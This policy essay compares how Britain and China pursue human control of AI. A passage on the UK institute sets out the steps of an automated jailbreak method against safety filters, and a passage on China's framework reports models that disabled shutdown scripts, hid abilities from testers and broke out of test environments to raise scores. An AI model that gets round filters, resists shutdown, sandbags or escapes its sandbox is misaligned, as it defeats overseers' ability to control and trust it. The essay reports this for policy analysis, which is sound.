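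EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because legal protections also cover many non-citizens in the United States. The memorandum can't take away non-citizens' constitutional rights, and it separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution. The wording could still influence whom officials consider when they design a system's privacy checks.

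Other civil liberties groups opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), written with the libertarian Cato Institute and others, supported the company in the California case. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed.

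Supporters emphasise that the government depends on technology it didn't build. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, gives two largely favourable views of the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees it as a way for the government to use its power as a customer. The government offers companies contracts and help with security, and in return demands that they keep no kill switches. Buying from several rivals prevents any one of them from becoming indispensable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also welcomed the memorandum, particularly its plans for updated military policies and more technical staff (Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*).

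Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, especially in the principle that humans in the chain of command remain responsible for what AI does. He questions whether people will trust this administration to follow its own rules. He also asks how the country benefits from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

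Nguyen argues that the supplier clause settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what the system may lawfully do. Anthropic tried to decide some of this through its contract, while the Pentagon insisted on its own reading of the law. Nguyen wants Congress to put the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the assurance rules and the revised weapons policy into law. A statute would bind the Pentagon as well as its suppliers, so a company could accept "any lawful use" without trusting the Pentagon to define it.

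## How Britain and China frame the same objective

British and Chinese officials both want humans to stay in control of AI. Britain relies mainly on a government institute that tests models, most of them foreign, and companies can decline to cooperate. Chinese official texts use "controllable" to mean both that people can stop an AI system that misbehaves and that no foreign supplier can cut China off from the technology.

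### From AI safety to AI security

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to eWeek, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties to the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

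Kyle said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The clearest change was therefore the loss of work on social harms. The announcement didn't mention loss of control, but in a statement to Parliament ten days later, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. It also promised to test models from any country, open or closed. That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended.

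Critics saw a turn towards military use. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* argues that putting leading models into defence work can itself endanger national security, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities. The government also has a possible conflict of interest, because it may become a customer of a company whose models its institute tests. On the day of the renaming, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. The UK institute has nevertheless kept publishing ways to defeat Anthropic's safeguards.

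### What the institute's tests found

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But experts needed more than 7 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, compared with about 10 minutes in a model released six months earlier. This is a large improvement, although seven hours is still only a day's work for an expert. The comparison also covers only two models, and the institute found that safeguards varied greatly between developers and between subjects.

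The institute also helped run the 2025 public exercise in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models acting as agents. More than 60,000 attempts, roughly one in thirty, succeeded.

In February 2026 its researchers automated the search for jailbreaks in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. Their program learns only whether a filter has blocked a request, which is hard to use at first because the filter blocks every early attempt. The program gets round this as follows:

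1. It replaces much of a forbidden request with random characters, until the filter lets some versions through.
2. It looks for versions near the boundary, which the filter sometimes blocks and sometimes passes.
3. It adds a string of text to these versions, makes small changes to the string, and keeps the changes that get more of them through.
4. It gradually restores the original request, improving the string at each stage.

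The finished string also worked on forbidden requests that the program hadn't used. The method defeated Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and the filter on requests to OpenAI's GPT-5, for a few hundred dollars each. But it needed hundreds of thousands of queries, and the filters blocked many of them. A developer can therefore catch such an attack by looking for accounts that trigger the filter unusually often, but only if the model is closed.

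Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and that its early access has been under threat. The secret American framework for testing models could also cut off that access. The institute can test open-weight models without permission, but only after their release.

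### A voluntary code for securing AI systems

Britain's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published two weeks before the renaming, deals with attacks on AI systems. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. They address familiar weaknesses, such as careless suppliers and poor access controls, and threats specific to AI, including data poisoning, the subject of the 250-document study the institute later co-wrote.

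Suppose a British hospital uses Alder, the imaginary model from earlier sections. Under the code, Alder's developer should record where the training data came from and publish cryptographic fingerprints of the model's components, so the hospital can check that it received the right files. The developer should also treat a major update as a new version, test it again, and help customers prepare for it, for example by letting them try it first. This helps with the problem that the American supplier clause raises, since a customer that has already tried a repair can approve it sooner.

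The code doesn't specify which questions Alder should refuse. A model could meet all 13 principles and still explain how to make a pathogen if its developer had never trained it to refuse. The code leaves that part of AI security to the institute's tests and the companies' own policies.

The British government took the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation whose members include companies and governments from around the world. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard is also voluntary, but a hospital or ministry can require suppliers to meet it in their contracts. Britain therefore has some influence over how companies build AI systems abroad, though it has no comparable law at home.

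### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

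- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail contains two demands, and current methods cannot meet the first. In a letter to Burnham the day before, the institute's leaders wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also found no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. A compact could more realistically require developers to find faults and intervene, but the institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are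 becoming harder to monitor, which makes even that more difficult.

Incident reports and outside checks are easier to achieve because they depend more on companies' cooperation than on a scientific breakthrough. But the statement doesn't specify who would count as independent, or what would happen to a developer that failed a check. The institute was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

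The statement included a promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under tougher rules and make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. It announced no British law on AI models. Burnham linked the need for stronger defences to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, in which the attackers probably used AI tools. But the bill doesn't cover government services, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should. The latest budget also provided £500 million for testing leading AI models, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

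### What China's framework asks

China's main guidance comes from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that guides the committee's work. They published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Government bodies, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped write it.

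Version 2.0 sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five levels of risk, based on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. A model that helps run power stations across a province would presumably rank far above the same model answering questions in one school.

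In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call version 2.0 of TC260's framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warned that flaws in an open model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". It proposed only to assess the spread of flaws more carefully. That might help a company that builds on a flawed model, but it does nothing to stop criminals from fine-tuning a sound model to remove its refusals.

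On misuse, TC260 wrote of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for weapons of mass destruction and missiles. It recommended leaving sensitive weapons data out of training, as *Deep Ignorance* did with biology. TC260 also warned that terrorists could acquire knowledge through models that look up documents. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering does little to prevent this.

To prevent loss of control over AI systems themselves, people should keep the final say at critical stages and have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for emergencies. These circuit breakers stop a system, unlike the method of the same name, which disrupts a model's internal signals. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that developers should be able to restore an earlier version. Emergency stops and version rollbacks suit closed models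 but not open-weight ones.

### Changes in version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) is more direct about these limits. Users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. TC260 also criticises closed models, because the company designs the safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users can't adjust them. This criticism suits China, whose companies publish the leading open models, but it is partly justified. Anthropic secretly limited some of Fable 5's answers, and closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in.

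Version 3.0 describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores. The last example resembles the July attack on Hugging Face, although TC260 names no company. These cases weaken the earlier confidence in one-click control, since a stop button is useful only if the model can't disable it. TC260 lists interrupting a model as a growing challenge.

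TC260 also covers more ways of manipulating a model than before. An attacker may alter its weights, plant a backdoor or poison its training data, and may also tamper with the web pages and documents it consults or the memory an AI agent keeps between tasks. TC260's definition of robustness includes resistance to malicious interference, which the American memorandum's definition doesn't mention.

The new version still calls innovation the first priority. It encourages officials to let companies test new technology in supervised "sandboxes", where mistakes do limited damage. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that TC260 also wants model developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses, disclosure of risks and duties to prevent misuse. Terrorists can ignore such rules, but the rules could influence companies that want to protect their reputation.

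### From guidance to binding rules

None of the three versions is binding, but Chinese officials can turn guidance into standards quickly. TC260 drafted a plan for standards four months after publishing version 1.0 in 2024, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by September 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited experts to help write a standard on grading risks. British guidance can also become a standard, as it did at ETSI, but China has stronger ways of enforcing standards.

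Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a national standard translated by CSET (2025), took effect in November 2025 and sets more detailed requirements. The 2024 document that preceded it specified that a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

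Those tests mainly concerned political and discriminatory content, so a high score would be little evidence of whether a model could help make a weapon. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviews scholarship that also finds that China's binding rules emphasise content safety over other risks. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the new standard, because competition is fierce and companies often replace their models.

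China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen risk monitoring and supervision. It puts AI safety into national law but does not set a test that models must pass before release.

China's binding rules are also hard to apply to open-weight models. The rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, so they barely affect a model downloaded abroad. The labelling rules are hard to enforce because, as Z.ai and Concordia AI acknowledge in their framework for open-weight models, anyone who runs such a model can remove its labels or disable the mechanism that adds them. China therefore has more legal power than Britain over online services, but much less over open-weight models, which are one of its AI companies' main exports.

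### "Independent and controllable"

The Chinese phrase *zizhu kekong*, usually translated "independent and controllable", has long expressed the aim of freeing important technology from foreign suppliers. Under this policy, a country controls a computer system if it can build it, repair it and keep it running without another country's permission. This is different from being able to correct a model's behaviour.

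Suppose a Chinese hospital used Alder through a foreign online service. The staff could check its answers and stop using it at any time, so they would have some control in the ordinary sense. But the system wouldn't be independent and controllable, because a foreign company or government could withdraw it. Replacing Alder with a Chinese agent running on Chinese chips would solve that problem, but the new agent might still ignore an order to stop.

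Xi Jinping used both meanings of "controllable" at a meeting of China's top leadership in April 2025. He called for an independent and controllable system of AI hardware and software, including advanced chips, and said that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. The aims are compatible, but officials can make progress on the first without achieving the second. Another common phrase, "secure and controllable", is ambiguous. China's National Security Law of 2015 applies it to core technologies and important information systems, and foreign companies feared at the time that officials would use it to favour domestic suppliers. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) uses the same phrase to describe a guiding principle of version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework.

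Version 3.0 lists interruptions in the supply of chips, software and services as a security risk, and attributes this risk to countries that use export controls and technological monopolies to hold others back. TC260 also warns that backdoors or flaws in chips could let someone steal a model's weights, alter the model or interrupt its operation. American proposals to track chips are likely to strengthen that suspicion. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

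Britain is also uneasy about depending on foreign suppliers. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country needed more British technology companies and announced a plan for AI hardware and chips. Her speech, in Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026), shares some of the aims of China's policy. But Kendall wanted to work with allies, and Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, runs on more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. For Britain, "leverage" seems to mean having something its suppliers need, a far less ambitious goal than doing without them.

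### Where the two approaches differ

| Question | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| What should be under control? | Dangerous abilities and the behaviour of leading models | The same, along with political content and the supply of technology |
| Who should have control? | Developers and operators, with checks by outside experts | Developers and operators, under the supervision of the state |
| What is the legal force? | Mostly voluntary tests, codes and standards | Voluntary framework, with binding rules for public services |
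| How do chips fit in? | Separate plans for hardware and data centres | Part of the AI safety framework itself |

Britain and China also differ politically in a way the second row doesn't show. Burnham wants independent experts to check developers and wants the public to hear about the risks. In China, the CAC both guides the committee that writes the guidance and enforces the rules on content. Sheehan and Singer observe that when Chinese officials worry about AI escaping human control, they also worry about it escaping the Communist Party's control. A system that reliably obeyed its operator could therefore meet the British demand for human control but fail the Chinese one if the operator used it to publish banned political material.

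British officials who find a dangerous weakness in a model can only ask the company to fix it, while Chinese officials have the legal power to keep a public AI service from operating, though they have mostly used it to control content. Neither country has a published legal standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks or tampering before its developer may release it.

### What the two countries could agree on

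Both governments want to keep AI from helping terrorists make weapons and want people to be able to stop AI systems. Both also worry about AI that improves itself. Burnham calls this a tipping point, and TC260 warns that humans might be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of progress. They also both accept the G20 as a forum, and version 2.0 named it among the places where countries should develop rules for AI.

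There is a precedent for a narrow agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was only a political commitment, and neither side could inspect the other's systems, but both gave up little because they already wanted to keep that power. A promise to maintain a working way to stop every powerful AI agent might be acceptable for the same reason.

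Sharing incident reports looks like the most useful next step. If an agent breaks out of a test environment in Beijing, developers in London and San Francisco need to know how it happened, and the report needn't reveal the model's weights. Britain and China could also develop common tests of whether an agent obeys a stop command. Tests of weapons knowledge would be harder to share, because a good test contains dangerous information.

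Britain presents itself as an "honest broker" for such a deal, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). China may not see it that way, because Britain's institute shares its research with allies and works closely with the security services, and the AI leaders Burnham consulted before the November statement came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two countries also don't always take the expected sides. In February 2025 China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, but Britain refused, partly because it thought the text didn't adequately address national security.

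Export controls are a more serious obstacle. China's TC260 treats them as a danger to AI security, while the United States, also a G20 member, uses them to protect its own AI security. A compact that covered chips would probably fail because of this disagreement, so its drafters would do better to leave chips out.

Even then, verification would be difficult. Britain can examine a Chinese open-weight model after its release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but a promise about self-improving AI covers work done inside a company before any release. To check it, inspectors would need access to the developer's computers and records. China would have to let foreigners into some of its most important companies, and Britain would have to get similar access to American companies, whose models its own institute can test only by invitation.
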